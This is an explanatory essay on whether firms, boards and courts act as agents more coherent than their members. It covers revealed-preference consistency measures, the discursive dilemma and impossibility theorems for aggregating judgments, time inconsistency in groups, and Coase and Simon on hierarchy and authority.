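# Firms, states and bureaucracies as agents more coherent than their members

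## What does it mean to call an organization a coherent agent?

An organization, such as a firm, a ministry or a court, is a set of members with assigned roles and agreed ways of reaching decisions. Economists, lawyers and journalists often treat an organization as a single decision maker with its own aims, opinions and plans, even though its members disagree, forget things and leave. Philosophers and social scientists have long argued over whether this describes anything real. The same question now arises for groups of AI systems that work together.

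An insurance company shows why an organization can seem more coherent than its members. A claims handler may refuse a claim on Friday afternoon that she would have paid on Monday morning, lose a file, and put off for a month the backlog she promised to clear by the weekend. The company still collects premiums on the due date, holds reserves against expected claims, and pays annuities on terms it agreed to forty years ago, before any of its current staff worked there.

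To test whether the insurer is more coherent than the handler, we first have to decide whether the insurer is an agent at all, in what respect it is coherent, and which person to compare it with.

### The conditions of agency

An agent is a system that forms goals and beliefs and acts on the beliefs to reach the goals, across varied circumstances. The philosopher Philip Pettit explains what this requires with a simple robot whose one goal is to keep the objects on a table upright. Its receptors scan the table and detect whether each glass, cup or bottle is upright. It has wheels to reach a fallen object, and grippers and levers to lift it.

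To count as an agent, the robot must form its picture of the table from the evidence, so that when a bottle falls, it registers the bottle as fallen. Its attitudes must also be consistent, since a robot that registered the same bottle as both standing and fallen would have no basis for acting. Finally, its movements must follow from its goal and its picture of the table together. A robot that correctly detected a fallen bottle and then pushed it off the table would fail this last condition.

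All of this has to hold when circumstances change. If the robot rights only one particular bottle in one spot, it is closer to an alarm clock than to an agent. But when it can also handle a taller bottle, a cup, or a new distance or direction, the simplest explanation of its behavior is that it is trying to keep things upright. It may still make mistakes, since the conditions only require it to work when things go well.

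The listed conditions don't include having a brain or being conscious, so an insurer could meet them. Its claims statistics and auditors are something like receptors, its reserves and forecasts are something like a picture of the world, and its staff act on both. Whether the insurer meets the conditions depends on how those parts work together. An organization that meets them is a group agent.

### Four kinds of coherence

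Coherence is the degree to which a system's judgments and choices fit together as the pursuit of one stable set of goals. An agent needs some coherence but can have more or less of it, and researchers often measure different things under that name.

One kind of coherence is consistency among judgments. Suppose the insurer's board accepts that expected losses on its flood policies exceed the premiums, and that it should stop selling any policy whose expected losses exceed its premiums, but also resolves to keep selling flood policies. No course of action is consistent with all three. Majority voting can produce this inconsistency even when every director's own opinions are consistent.

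Consistency among choices concerns what a system picks as its options and their prices change. If a buyer picks supplier A over B, B over C, and then C over A on unchanged terms, no ranking of the suppliers explains all three choices.

A coherent agent is also consistent over time. The board may decide this year to leave a flood-prone district after the next big flood, then renew the policies when the flood comes because refusing has become unpleasant. Economists call such a reversal time inconsistency, unless new information prompted it.

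Finally, noise is unwanted variation among decisions that should be the same. For example, two handlers at an insurer receive identical files, and one pays $4,000 while the other pays $9,000. Each handler may be consistent across her own files, one strict and the other generous, but the insurer is inconsistent because a customer's payment depends on who handles the file. An individual working alone can also be noisy, by treating the same file differently before and after lunch, but an organization can be noisy even when each of its members is consistent.

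### Money pumps and wasted budgets

Of the four, consistency among choices has the most developed mathematics. Its central requirement is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The standard argument for transitivity is the money pump. In one example, a driver who owns a hatchback prefers a station wagon to the hatchback, a van to the station wagon, and the hatchback to the van, and she will pay $100 each time to trade her car for one she prefers. A dealer trades her the station wagon, then the van, then the hatchback. She now has the car she began with and $300 less, and with the same preferences she has no reason to stop.

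A real driver would probably notice. The argument works only if she judges each trade on its own and never looks ahead, so it is better read as showing what is wrong with the preferences than as predicting that she will go bankrupt.

Shopping data seldom contain such a clear cycle, so economists look for the same fault in what people buy as prices change. For example, a shopper buys only meat and vegetables. In the first week meat costs $2 a kilo and vegetables $1, and she buys 4 kilos of meat and 2 of vegetables for $10. In the second week the prices swap, and she buys 2 kilos of meat and 4 of vegetables, again for $10. The second basket would have cost only $8 in the first week, so her choice that week revealed that she preferred the first basket. But the first basket would have cost only $8 in the second week, so her choice that week revealed that she preferred the second.

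A trader could exploit her by buying each basket in the week when it costs $8 and selling it to her in the week when she pays $10 for it. If p¹ and x¹ are the prices and purchases of the first week, and p² and x² are those of the second, his profit is p¹·(x¹ − x²) + p²·(x² − x¹) = $2 + $2 = $4. The money pump index is this profit as a share of what she spent, which here is 20 percent.

The general rule that she has broken is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. It forbids such reversals, including those that run through a long chain of purchases. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat shows why the rule matters: a set of purchases obeys it if and only if some utility function explains them all. A utility function assigns a number to every basket, and "explains" means that the shopper always bought the basket with the highest number among those she could afford. (The theorem considers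 only well-behaved functions, those that are continuous and rise with the quantity of each good.)

The rule alone gives a yes or a no, and most people fail it somewhere. The critical cost efficiency index measures how badly. It is the largest number e, between 0 and 1, for which some well-behaved utility function U satisfies

U(xᵗ) ≥ U(x) for every basket x with pᵗ·x ≤ e·(pᵗ·xᵗ),

at every purchase t. In words, the chosen basket only has to beat baskets that cost less than it by a certain margin, and the index shows how wide the margin must be before the contradictions disappear. Our shopper scores 0.8. Her two choices clash because each rejected basket was $2 cheaper than the one she bought, and they stop clashing once the test shrinks each $10 budget to $8. A score of 1 means no contradiction at all.

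In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2010) tested how consistently people choose by running a budget experiment with members of a representative panel of more than 2,000 Dutch-speaking households. The average score was 0.881, which means that participants wasted up to about 12 percent of their earnings on inconsistent choices. When the person who handled a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher, the household had 15 to 19 percent more wealth, even after adjusting for income. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the score may measure how well a person makes decisions in general.

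### Consistent at what?

If the score measured a general trait, a person who was consistent in one setting should be consistent in another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* with 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had records of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases over 24 consecutive months, and they invited the same customers to a 22-round experiment. In each round, a participant divided 100 tokens between two accounts with different exchange rates into cash, knowing that only one account, chosen at random with equal probability, would pay out.

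The average consistency scores were nearly identical, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. Randomly generated choices scored far lower, and only 1.5 percent of the simulated scores in the experiment exceeded 0.9. But the correlation between customers' scores in the two settings was close to zero and statistically insignificant, as it was for three other measures of consistency, including the money pump index.

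The result partly reflects problems of measurement. When the researchers compared each customer's score with scores from reshuffled versions of the same customer's choices, about 77 percent of participants in the experiment did significantly better than chance at the 5 percent level, against about 23 percent in the supermarket. Supermarket scores therefore contain a good deal of luck, which weakens their correlation with any other measure. They were barely stable even in their own setting. Among customers with four years of records, scores from one pair of years correlated with scores from the other pair at between 0.11 and 0.19. The index also assumes that tastes stay fixed, so a shopper who stopped liking pork halfway through the two years could look inconsistent.

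Luck is at most part of the explanation, though. When Chen and colleagues made stronger assumptions about what shoppers want, the correlations within the supermarket data rose substantially, while the correlation between supermarket and experiment stayed near zero. In a separate experiment, 302 people made choices about risk, about sharing money with a stranger and about food, and the correlations between their scores on the three tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. So something does seem to carry over between similar tasks in similar surroundings, but not from the laboratory-style task to supermarket shopping.

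A claim that an organization is "more coherent" than its members therefore needs to specify a domain. If a person's consistency in choosing among gambles is a poor guide to her consistency in buying groceries, there is little reason to assume that a firm that prices consistently also hires consistently. The assumption is even weaker for a firm, where pricing and hiring are usually done by different people following different procedures.

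### Coherence without skill or good purposes

A participant can also get a perfect score while making poor decisions. In the token experiment, someone who put all 100 tokens into the left-hand account every time would score exactly 1, because her choices fit a simple utility function in which she cares overwhelmingly about money in that account. Yet both accounts are equally likely to pay, so whenever the right-hand account has the better exchange rate, she could have had a larger prize at the same odds. The consistency index does not detect such mistakes, so Choi and colleagues tested for them separately.

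Capability, or how much a system can get done, is different from coherence. An insurer that refused every claim would be perfectly consistent from one handler to the next, but it would soon lose its customers. A research institute can produce excellent science even while its departments duplicate each other's work and argue over the same equipment.

Coherence also differs from alignment, which is agreement between what a system does and what its designers, or the people it serves, intend. Choi and colleagues state that their test allows any consistent ordering of preferences, however odd or nasty. An insurer whose rules and bonuses all served to delay valid claims until the claimants gave up might be very coherent, but its policyholders would be better off if it were less so.

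### More coherent than which member?

"More coherent than its members" can mean more coherent than the average member or more coherent than the best one. Suppose five people buy supplies for a firm and score 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 on a consistency test. Working as a committee, they score 0.93, which is above their average of 0.90 but below the best buyer's score. The average is the relevant comparison if the firm would otherwise give the job to whoever is free. If the firm knows who its best buyer is and could put her in charge, the comparison with her is relevant.

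Both can mislead if the five scores come from a different task. Given what Chen and colleagues found, scores from the buyers' private shopping may have almost no bearing on how they buy for a firm. A fairer baseline is a member doing the same job alone, with the same information, time and rewards. If the buyers averaged 0.94 when each did the committee's work separately, the committee would have added nothing, and the apparent gain over their private shopping would come from the conditions of the job, such as printed price lists, a fixed budget and no hungry children to distract them.

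That baseline is the most informative and often the hardest to get. Nobody can design an airliner or run a tax authority alone, so for large tasks the comparison has to be made on one part of the task at a time, if at all. It is also easy to use a more convenient measure instead. For example, one survey asked people to rank organizations by how coherent they seemed, which records impressions but doesn't compare any organization with its own members.

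### Real agents, legal fictions or useful descriptions

All of these measures can produce a number for a firm even if the firm is not an agent. People have long disagreed about whether firms are agents.

Pettit and the political theorist Christian List are realists. They hold that an organization that meets the conditions set out for the robot is an agent in the same sense as the robot and a person are, though it is much simpler than a person. Its procedures for taking in evidence, reaching a judgment, detecting conflicts with earlier judgments, and acting on the outcome do some of what thinking does for an individual. Everything the organization does, it does through people, and List and Pettit do not suppose that it has a group mind separate from its members. But they hold that its judgments can differ from what most of its members think on each question, so a description of the members'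 opinions can leave out what the organization is committed to.

The economists Jensen and Meckling took nearly the opposite view in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). They described most organizations as "legal fictions", artificial constructs that let the law treat an organization as an individual, and said they serve as a nexus for contracts among individuals. They applied this to universities, hospitals, cities and the federal government as well as to firms. On their account, only individuals have goals, and a firm's behavior is the balance those individuals reach as they pursue their conflicting goals under the contracts. They compared the firm to a market. Nobody thinks the wheat market has intentions, even though the price of wheat responds to news, often sensibly.

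Jensen and Meckling used their definition to argue that it is seriously misleading to ask what a firm's objective should be or whether it has social responsibilities, since both questions treat the firm as a person. David Gindis's *On the Origins, Meaning and Influence of Jensen and Meckling's Definition* connects the definition to American politics in the early 1970s and traces how the two economists later used it in the public debate over regulating corporations. That history explains some of the sharp wording, but it doesn't show that the definition is wrong.

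Jensen and Meckling call the firm a legal fiction, but in their own description it has contracts with its workers, suppliers and customers, which makes it a party to the agreements that are supposed to explain it. A firm can own a building, borrow against it and be sued, and it still owns the building after every shareholder has sold their shares, so it is more than a figure of speech. But its legal status doesn't settle whether it is an agent, since a newborn baby can own a building too.

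The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached such disputes through prediction. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a method he called the intentional stance. We treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its position and purpose, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants in light of those beliefs. In the physical stance, we predict from a thing's physical makeup and the laws of nature. In the design stance, we predict that a thing will do what its makers designed it to do, such as that an alarm clock will ring at the hour it is set for.

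Dennett held that if the intentional stance reliably predicts a great deal of a thing's behavior, that thing really has beliefs. He thought belief was objective, but that an observer can detect it only by taking the stance and seeing how well it predicts. In *Interpreting Organizations*, Deborah Tollefsen applied this approach to organizations and concluded that they are genuine agents. She also required that an agent have a point of view from which it deliberates and can bear responsibility, and argued that organizations have one.

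The usual worry is that the approach counts too many things as agents. Dennett applied it to thermostats, clams, apple trees and even lightning, which an electrician had told him "always wants to find the best way to ground". If lightning qualifies, calling an insurer an agent tells us little about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* argues more modestly that the success of explanations that give groups intentions is some evidence that the intentions are real, though false theories sometimes explain things well too. Other philosophers accept that attributing beliefs to groups helps predict what they do, but deny that groups have beliefs. They say that a group can accept a claim without believing it, as a lawyer accepts her client's story for the purposes of a trial.

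### What evidence could decide

The consistency scores described earlier are of limited help because they show only that choices look as if they came from one set of preferences. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which people whose choices passed the test were often following rules of thumb that imitate utility maximization. A firm that followed a purchasing manual to the letter might get a perfect score, and we could predict its purchases from the manual without mentioning goals.

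A better test is a situation the manual does not cover, such as a new kind of disaster. One observer predicts the insurer's response from its rulebook, another from the separate interests and contracts of its managers, staff and shareholders, and a third from the insurer's goals and what it has had the chance to learn. If the prediction from goals is the most accurate across many such surprises, the case for calling the insurer an agent becomes strong, because robustness to changed circumstances is what distinguished the robot from the alarm clock. If the prediction from individual interests is the most accurate, the evidence favors Jensen and Meckling's view.

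Changes to pay provide another test. A new, badly drafted bonus scheme might reward handlers for closing files quickly, and the quality of their decisions might fall. On either view, conduct changes at first. If the insurer is an agent with a stable goal, its own audits should detect the decline and its managers should rewrite the scheme. If it is only a balance of individual interests, the new pattern should last as long as it suits the people with the power to change it. The test is imperfect because shareholders may also want the scheme fixed for their own reasons. Repeated correction by people who gain nothing from it personally would be harder for the contractual account to explain.

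Evidence of this kind bears much less on the dispute between realists and followers of Dennett, largely because List and Pettit build on Dennett's account and accept successful prediction as a sign of agency. The two sides disagree about cases like a company whose sole owner makes every decision. An outsider can predict the company's conduct very well by treating it as an agent, but the owner alone weighs the evidence and settles conflicts. A realist who looks for those processes in the organization will say that the owner is the agent. Such a company can be steady and purposeful, and it will be about as coherent as its owner.

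## Can consistent people make an inconsistent group?

A company with several owners has to turn their opinions into one decision before it can act. Social scientists call this aggregation, and majority voting is the most familiar method. A fair vote among consistent people often gives consistent results, but it can give inconsistent ones even when every voter is honest and well informed.

### A majority that contradicts itself

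Pettit illustrates the problem using three people, A, B and C, who vote on three claims, p, q and r, and then on whether all three are true. Suppose they are the directors of an insurer, deciding whether to open an office abroad. They agree that the company should open it only if there are enough customers (p), the local regulator will grant a license (q), and the company can spare the capital (r).

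| | p | q | r | p and q and r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | no | yes | no |
| C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each director is consistent. A, for example, doubts that the company can spare the capital, so she denies that all three conditions hold. But the board affirms each condition by two votes to one and unanimously denies that all three hold. If a shareholder asks why the company isn't opening the office, the board cannot name a condition it believes is unmet.

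Majority votes on connected questions can give inconsistent answers even when every voter is consistent, a problem philosophers call a discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first described it in courts with several judges. In one of their examples, a defendant should get a retrial if his first trial used inadmissible evidence or if his confession was forced. One judge finds only that the evidence was inadmissible, another finds only that the confession was forced, and the third finds neither. Two of the three judges therefore favor a retrial, but a majority rejects each ground for one. The defendant gets a retrial if the court counts votes on the outcome, but not if it counts votes on each ground.

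How often this contradiction occurs depends on how opinions are spread. If the three directors answered each of the three questions by tossing a coin, 42 of the 512 possible combinations of answers, or about 8 percent, would produce it. But the majority would affirm all three conditions in only 64 combinations, and those include all 42 contradictions, so a coin-tossing board that affirmed all three would contradict itself about two times in three. Real directors read the same reports and talk to each other, which usually makes their answers more alike and the contradiction rarer.

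### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting might just be a poor rule that a cleverer one could replace. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule for combining judgments can meet all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of opinions, as long as each member is consistent and has a view on every question.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are consistent too, and they cover every question on the agenda.
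- Anonymity: all members count equally, so the result stays the same if two members swap opinions.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on what the members think of that claim, and it depends on their opinions in the same way for every claim.

The theorem holds for any group of two or more people whose agenda contains suitably connected claims, such as p, q, "p and q", and their negations.

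For three members, a single pattern of votes is enough to prove it. Under anonymity and systematicity, the group's answer on a claim can depend only on how many members accept it. The group must also accept exactly one of p and "not p". When two members accept p, one accepts "not p", so a claim with two supporters must get the opposite answer from a claim with one.

Now suppose that A accepts p, q and r, B accepts p and q but not r, and C accepts only r. Each of the three claims has two supporters, but only A accepts "p and q and r". The group must therefore give the same answer to p, q and r, and the opposite answer to "p and q and r". This is a contradiction either way, because the group either accepts all three claims and denies that they are all true, or rejects all three and affirms that they are all true.

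Preferences cause similar trouble, as the Marquis de Condorcet found in the eighteenth century. Suppose one director ranks three cities Lisbon, Madrid, Rome, a second ranks them Madrid, Rome, Lisbon, and a third ranks them Rome, Lisbon, Madrid. Majorities then prefer Lisbon to Madrid, Madrid to Rome, and Rome to Lisbon. This is the kind of cycle that let a dealer drain money from the car owner, although no director has cyclical preferences. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions. The group ranking must follow any unanimous preference, its order for any two options must depend only on how the members rank those two, and no single member may dictate the result. List and Pettit compared Arrow's theorem with their own, which also concerns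 groups that treat connected questions separately.

### Partners who differ in patience

Members can also agree on all the facts and disagree about how long to wait. Economists describe a person's patience with a discount factor, the number by which the person multiplies the value of a benefit for each year of delay. Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, studied groups whose members have different discount factors but share a single stream of benefits. They proved that every efficient, non-dictatorial way of combining the members' utility functions is time-inconsistent. Efficient means that the group never chooses a plan when another would be better for some members and worse for none. They also showed that such a group's decisions are intransitive if it votes by a non-dictatorial method.

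For example, two partners have yearly discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and their partnership gives them equal weight. To the partnership, an amount x that arrives in t years is worth

x · (0.9ᵗ + 0.5ᵗ) / 2.

If the partnership is offered 10 now or 14 next year, it values the 14 at 14 × 0.7 = 9.8, so it takes the 10. If both payments are delayed by a year, it values the 10 at 7.0 and the 14 at 14 × 0.53 = 7.42, so it plans to wait for the 14. But a year later it again faces 10 now or 14 next year, and it abandons its plan and takes the 10, although nobody has learned anything new.

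The patient partner always wants to wait, and the impatient one always wants the earlier payment. When the earlier payment is available now, the patient partner gains 2.6 from waiting and the impatient partner loses 3, by their own valuations. When both payments are a year further off, the patient partner still gains 2.34, but the impatient partner loses only 1.5 because he cares little about anything so distant. The partnership therefore plans to wait, but takes the earlier payment once it is available.

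Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, replied that the theorem relies on an assumption that Jackson and Yariv left largely implicit. They separated three properties:

- Time consistency: a plan that is best today is still best tomorrow.
- Time invariance: the group ranks future plans in the same way from every date, so that "10 now or 14 next year" gets the same answer in any year.
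- Stationarity: on any one date, pushing two plans back by a year doesn't change which is better.

Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. A group that takes its members' different discount factors into account cannot have stationary preferences. The partnership, for example, chooses 10 now over 14 next year, but 14 in two years over 10 in one. Such a group must therefore give up either time consistency or time invariance. Jackson and Yariv assumed time invariance, so the groups they studied had to be time-inconsistent.

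If the group gives up time invariance instead, it can keep to its plans. Millner and Heal showed that it has to multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor every year, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. If member i starts with weight wᵢ and has discount factor βᵢ, the weight after τ years is

wᵢ(τ) = wᵢβᵢ^τ / Σⱼ wⱼβⱼ^τ.

After one year, the patient partner has a weight of about 0.64 and the impatient one about 0.36. The partnership now values 14 next year at about 10.6, which is more than 10, so it waits as planned. To stay consistent, the partnership must let the impatient partner lose almost all his influence. After ten years he has less than 0.3 percent of the weight.

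Millner and Heal defend such shifting weights with a story about twins. Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday, and a planner splits it equally. Ada spends her share quickly, while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner with time-invariant preferences would look only at the future, treat the sisters' claims as equal, and give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would think this unfair to Bertha. The shifting weights avoid this transfer because they are equivalent to counting each sister's benefits from the day of the inheritance, with weights that never change.

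The defense is weaker when the members change. In another of their examples, a nation discovers an oil deposit that will last for generations, and the citizens alive at each time decide how much to extract. Each generation has its own mix of patient and impatient people, and no reason to give its impatient members less influence just because the oil was found long ago. Millner and Heal think time invariance is more plausible in this case. A company whose directors change while the mix of patience on its board stays about the same resembles the oil nation more than the twins, so its plans are at risk unless something besides the directors' current preferences holds them in place.

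The laboratory evidence doesn't settle how often groups behave this way. Jackson and Yariv found that fewer than 2 percent of subjects who chose on behalf of a group were time consistent, but Millner and Heal point out that those subjects made one-off choices and never had a chance to abandon a plan.

### Ways out and what they cost

A group can get around the theorem on judgments only by giving up at least one of the theorem's conditions. The crudest way is to give up anonymity and let one person decide everything. The group is then as consistent as that person, but it makes no use of what the others know. A milder version lets the chair decide only when the group's votes conflict, and in most large organizations a superior's command can also settle such conflicts.

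Another way is to choose members whose disagreements follow a simple pattern. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) showed that the paradox disappears under unidimensional alignment, which means the members can stand in a row so that, for each claim, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose opinions are consistent. A, B and C cannot form such a row, because each is the only one to reject some condition, so all three would have to stand at one of the row's two ends. A company could recruit directors who fit the pattern, but it would lose some of the variety of opinion that makes a board useful, and a new question could still break the pattern.

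A group can also decline to answer some questions. If the insurer's board accepted only what all its directors accepted, it would hold that the conditions are not all met and take no position on which of them fails. Such judgments never conflict. But List and Pettit argue that a group must take a position on the main issues it faces to work well as an agent, and a board that needs unanimity will often fail to do so.

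Many writers on the subject prefer that the group vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. Gaus (2012), in *Constructivist and Ecological Modeling of Group Rationality*, notes that List and Pettit give this procedure general though qualified support. Its great advantage is that the group can always give reasons for what it does. But in Pettit's table, the board would affirm p, q and r, and so open an office that every director thinks it should not open. The procedure also gives members a reason to lie. If A expects this outcome, she can prevent it by voting against p even though she believes it. The group must also first agree on which claims are the premises, which can be as contentious as the decision itself.

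A group can avoid contradicting itself by taking questions one at a time and letting earlier answers bind later ones, but the result then depends on the order of the questions. Suppose the directors vote on p, q and r first. They affirm each one, so they must conclude that all three conditions hold, and the office opens. If they first vote on whether all three hold, they say no. They then affirm p and q, and must reject r, even though two of the three directors accept it. If they leave p or q until last, they must reject that one instead. The same directors with the same opinions can commit the company to any of four sets of judgments, and whoever sets the agenda can choose among them.

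Binding decisions would also keep the two partners to their plan, but the result would again depend on history. They wait for the 14 if they sign a contract a year before the first payment, but take the 10 if they don't discuss the matter until that payment is available. An old decision may also rest on facts that have since changed, and a group that can never reopen it will be consistent but keep repeating its mistakes.

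### "Made, not born"

List and Pettit also describe a more flexible procedure they call a straw vote. The members vote on each claim as it comes up and compare the result with the group's earlier judgments. If there is a conflict, they consider every change that would remove it and vote on which to make. The insurer's secretary, for example, might tell the directors that they have affirmed all three conditions separately and denied them together. They could then drop p, q or r, or accept that all three hold and open the office.

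This is close to what a sensible person does when she notices that two of her beliefs conflict. It gives up systematicity, because the group's final view of r now depends partly on what the members think about p and q. It also takes time and can fail. Flanagan (2017) points out in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* that a vote among three or more possible revisions can run in a cycle. For example, A's first choice to drop might be r, followed by q and then p; B's might be q, followed by p and then r; and C's might be p, followed by r and then q. Majorities would then rather drop r than q, q than p, and p than r. The directors would need further discussion, or a chair with the power to end it.

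In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that every group that avows purposes will face the dilemma, and needs some such procedure to impose "the discipline of reason" on its collective judgments. A group that meets only once may avoid the dilemma by luck, but one that pursues a purpose for years keeps accumulating judgments, and sooner or later a majority will favor an answer that conflicts with them.

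Pettit concludes that group agents are "made, not born". A few consistent people with a voting rule don't yet meet the conditions he set for the robot, since as a group they may affirm and deny the same thing. They also need a way to notice and repair conflicts, and they have to accept the result even when they would have voted otherwise. On this account, an organization's coherence comes at least as much from its procedures as from its members.

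Gaus contrasts this "constructivist" account with an ecological one, inspired by Friedrich Hayek, Vernon Smith and Gerd Gigerenzer. In the tradition of Hayek and Smith, people acting separately can produce a sensible overall result by following rules and habits that nobody designed for the purpose, as happens in many markets. This gives reason to doubt that explicit reasoning is the only source of order in a group. It is a weaker objection to Pettit's claim about agency, because a market can use information well without having a goal.

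### Does the theorem show that groups have minds of their own?

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit use the theorem to support their realism about group agents. If a group stays consistent by giving up systematicity, its judgment on a claim may not follow from its members' opinions on that claim. They infer that we have little chance of understanding or influencing such a group if we look only at individuals. They call such a group's autonomy "epistemological rather than ontological" because it concerns how we can know and explain the group.

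The theorem implies that a group's intentions cannot always be rational and also always follow from its members' attitudes by a fixed rule. List and Pettit keep rationality and give up the fixed rule. Flanagan accepts the theorem but argues that we cannot give up the rule, because we need it to find out what a group intends. We can learn a person's intentions by asking her, without knowing anything about her brain, but a group has no comparable access to its own attitudes, so we know what a legislature intends only from its members' attitudes and the rule that combines them. If so, group agency, unlike individual agency, is not wholly rational. Flanagan notes that when majorities on a court conflict, the judges take no further vote on which to revise, and people still speak of what the court intended.

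List and Pettit partly answer this in their book. They say we regard a group as an agent only when we think something is wrong if its attitudes are inconsistent, and people do criticize courts that contradict themselves. But people may not hold courts and individuals to the same standard. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports what it describes as a first empirical test of the argument that the dilemma gives us reason to believe in group minds. The test found no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members, but found signs that people expect less rationality from majority voting than from individuals. The paper concludes that judgment aggregation theory is a guide to designing institutions and has no bearing on whether groups have minds.

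In *Must Group Agents Be Rational?*, a critical notice of *Group Agency*, the economist Robert Sugden (2012) questioned whether group agents have to be rational. Individuals give some grounds for doubt, since the participants in Choi and colleagues' experiment made inconsistent choices but were still agents. List and Pettit answer that tolerating inconsistency is unattractive, especially for a group that seeks to be an agent. Their answer is most convincing for judgments that the group has to act on, since the insurer cannot both open the office and not open it. Contradictions between judgments that the group does not act on, such as those in two forgotten memos, might do no harm for years.

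### How a real board decides

In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) criticize the theorem's conditions more directly. They argue that the conditions don't describe how groups deliberate or, with one exception, how groups should. Their evidence comes from interviews with 21 people about the International Accounting Standards Board, whose standards have been mandatory for listed companies in the European Union since 2005.

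Two men chose the board's fourteen founding members, looking for people who were largely of like mind, so the board would not contain every possible combination of opinions. It still split over fair value accounting, which records assets and liabilities at current market value. Opponents called its supporters "space cadets" and were called "dinosaurs" in return. The members also had unequal influence. The fair value group dominated discussions through forceful personalities and, in some cases, because they were native English speakers and many of their opponents were not. The board's procedures required separate technical staff to draft the proposals. But some members wrote passages for the staff to insert word for word, which gave them influence over what the board was asked to decide as well as over its decisions.

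The board's predecessor also departed from systematicity. In 1995 it had three years to produce a set of core standards. If it missed the deadline, the international body of stock market regulators would not endorse any of its standards. To save time, it copied much of an American standard on financial instruments almost verbatim. Its members spent little time on the details and approved the standard because they wanted their organization to survive.

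Alexander and Morley don't think these groups should have followed the conditions more closely. A board has good reason to give its finance director extra weight on financial questions. It doesn't need a rule that can handle opinions no plausible member would hold. If it considered each claim in isolation, it couldn't strike compromises or ask whether a set of standards made sense as a whole. The exception is collective rationality, which they accept as a reasonable ideal, especially its demand for consistency.

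List and Pettit had already conceded some of this. They consider anonymity essential only for democratic groups, allow a division of labor among experts, and recommend giving up systematicity. But they defend universal domain, saying that even an ideal panel of experts will often disagree in ways that fit no neat pattern. Alexander and Morley cite contrary evidence from Regenwetter and colleagues, who found that majority cycles in preferences do not occur "under most reasonable circumstances".

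A board that breaks all four conditions doesn't refute the theorem, which only shows that no group can satisfy them together. The interviews are stronger evidence against the claim that we cannot understand a group by looking at individuals. The board's decisions make sense once we know about the personalities, the deadline and the need to win endorsement. We could not have predicted them just from how each member would have voted on each claim. List and Pettit are right that this information isn't enough, but Alexander and Morley show that an observer can often get more.

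The case also shows a source of inconsistency that has little to do with voting. The board had a "conceptual framework", a document that defines terms such as "liability" so that all its standards use them consistently. The board withdrew a proposed revision of one standard after critics noticed that it defined a liability differently from the framework. But a published standard on financial instruments contained a very similar definition and stayed in force. Alexander and Morley attribute such lapses to how hard it is to think through the implications of so many pages of regulation. A better voting rule would not have helped, because a board can only vote to remove contradictions that somebody has found.

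## How do hierarchy and incentives make people pursue one goal?

After a board reaches a consistent decision, other people have to carry it out. Most of them had no vote, and many want unrelated things, such as a raise, an easy week or a job closer to home. Coherence here means consistency among all these people's choices. Organizations try to achieve it by giving orders and by shaping pay and loyalties so that members choose to help.

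### Orders in place of bargains

Economists usually explain how strangers coordinate with prices. When roofers' wages rise in one town, roofers move there without anyone telling them to. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, observed that inside a company, a workman changes departments because his employer tells him to, rather than in response to prices.

Coase argued that firms exist because using prices is costly. Someone has to find out the prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An insurer that hired its claims staff this way would have to bargain over every damaged roof. It also can't know in January which town a storm will hit in October, so it can't write a contract that lists every task. Instead it employs adjusters, who agree to follow its directions in return for a wage, within limits stated in the contract. The insurer decides the details later.

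Coase argued that direction also has costs, because managers make more mistakes about where to put people and equipment as a firm takes on more activities, especially if those activities are far apart or unlike each other. The firm stops growing when organizing one more transaction internally would cost as much as buying on the market or leaving the work to another firm.

An employee agrees to one wage for a whole range of tasks, whereas a shopper pays a separate price for each item. Coase found a similar distinction in employment law, which separates a servant, whom the master can tell when and how to work, from a contractor, who only promises a result. The difference weakens an argument that the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz made in 1972, that employers have no special authority. They compared telling an employee to type a letter with telling a grocer which brand of tuna to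 sell, since in both cases either side can stop dealing with the other.

### Accepting a decision without checking it

In *Administrative Behavior*, first published in 1947, Herbert Simon (1997) wrote that a subordinate accepts authority when she lets a superior's decision guide her without examining its merits. She does so only for a limited range of orders, which Simon called the "zone of acceptance". An insurance adjuster may drive to a flooded town on a Sunday because her manager asks, but refuse to forge a signature. Simon thought that habit, leadership and a shared purpose do at least as much as threats to secure obedience.

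On this definition, a subordinate can also have authority over a superior. An executive who accepts his secretary's recommendation about file cabinets without checking it is accepting her authority. The formal lines on an organization chart matter most when people cannot agree and someone has to end the debate.

Ending a debate can help a group more than finding the best answer. Simon imagines ten people building a boat. If each follows his own plan, the boat will probably not be very seaworthy. They would do better all following the same mediocre design.

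Superiors rarely dictate every action. More often they supply what Simon called the premises of a decision, which are the values it should serve and the facts it should take into account. Simonsen's *Simon, Administrative Behavior* quotes Simon's example of a park foreman, who chooses among cutting grass, planting, maintaining roads and cleaning up. Law and public opinion set the standards of appearance and cleanliness, and his budget and unit costs determine what he can afford. The foreman makes the choice, but mostly from premises other people gave him.

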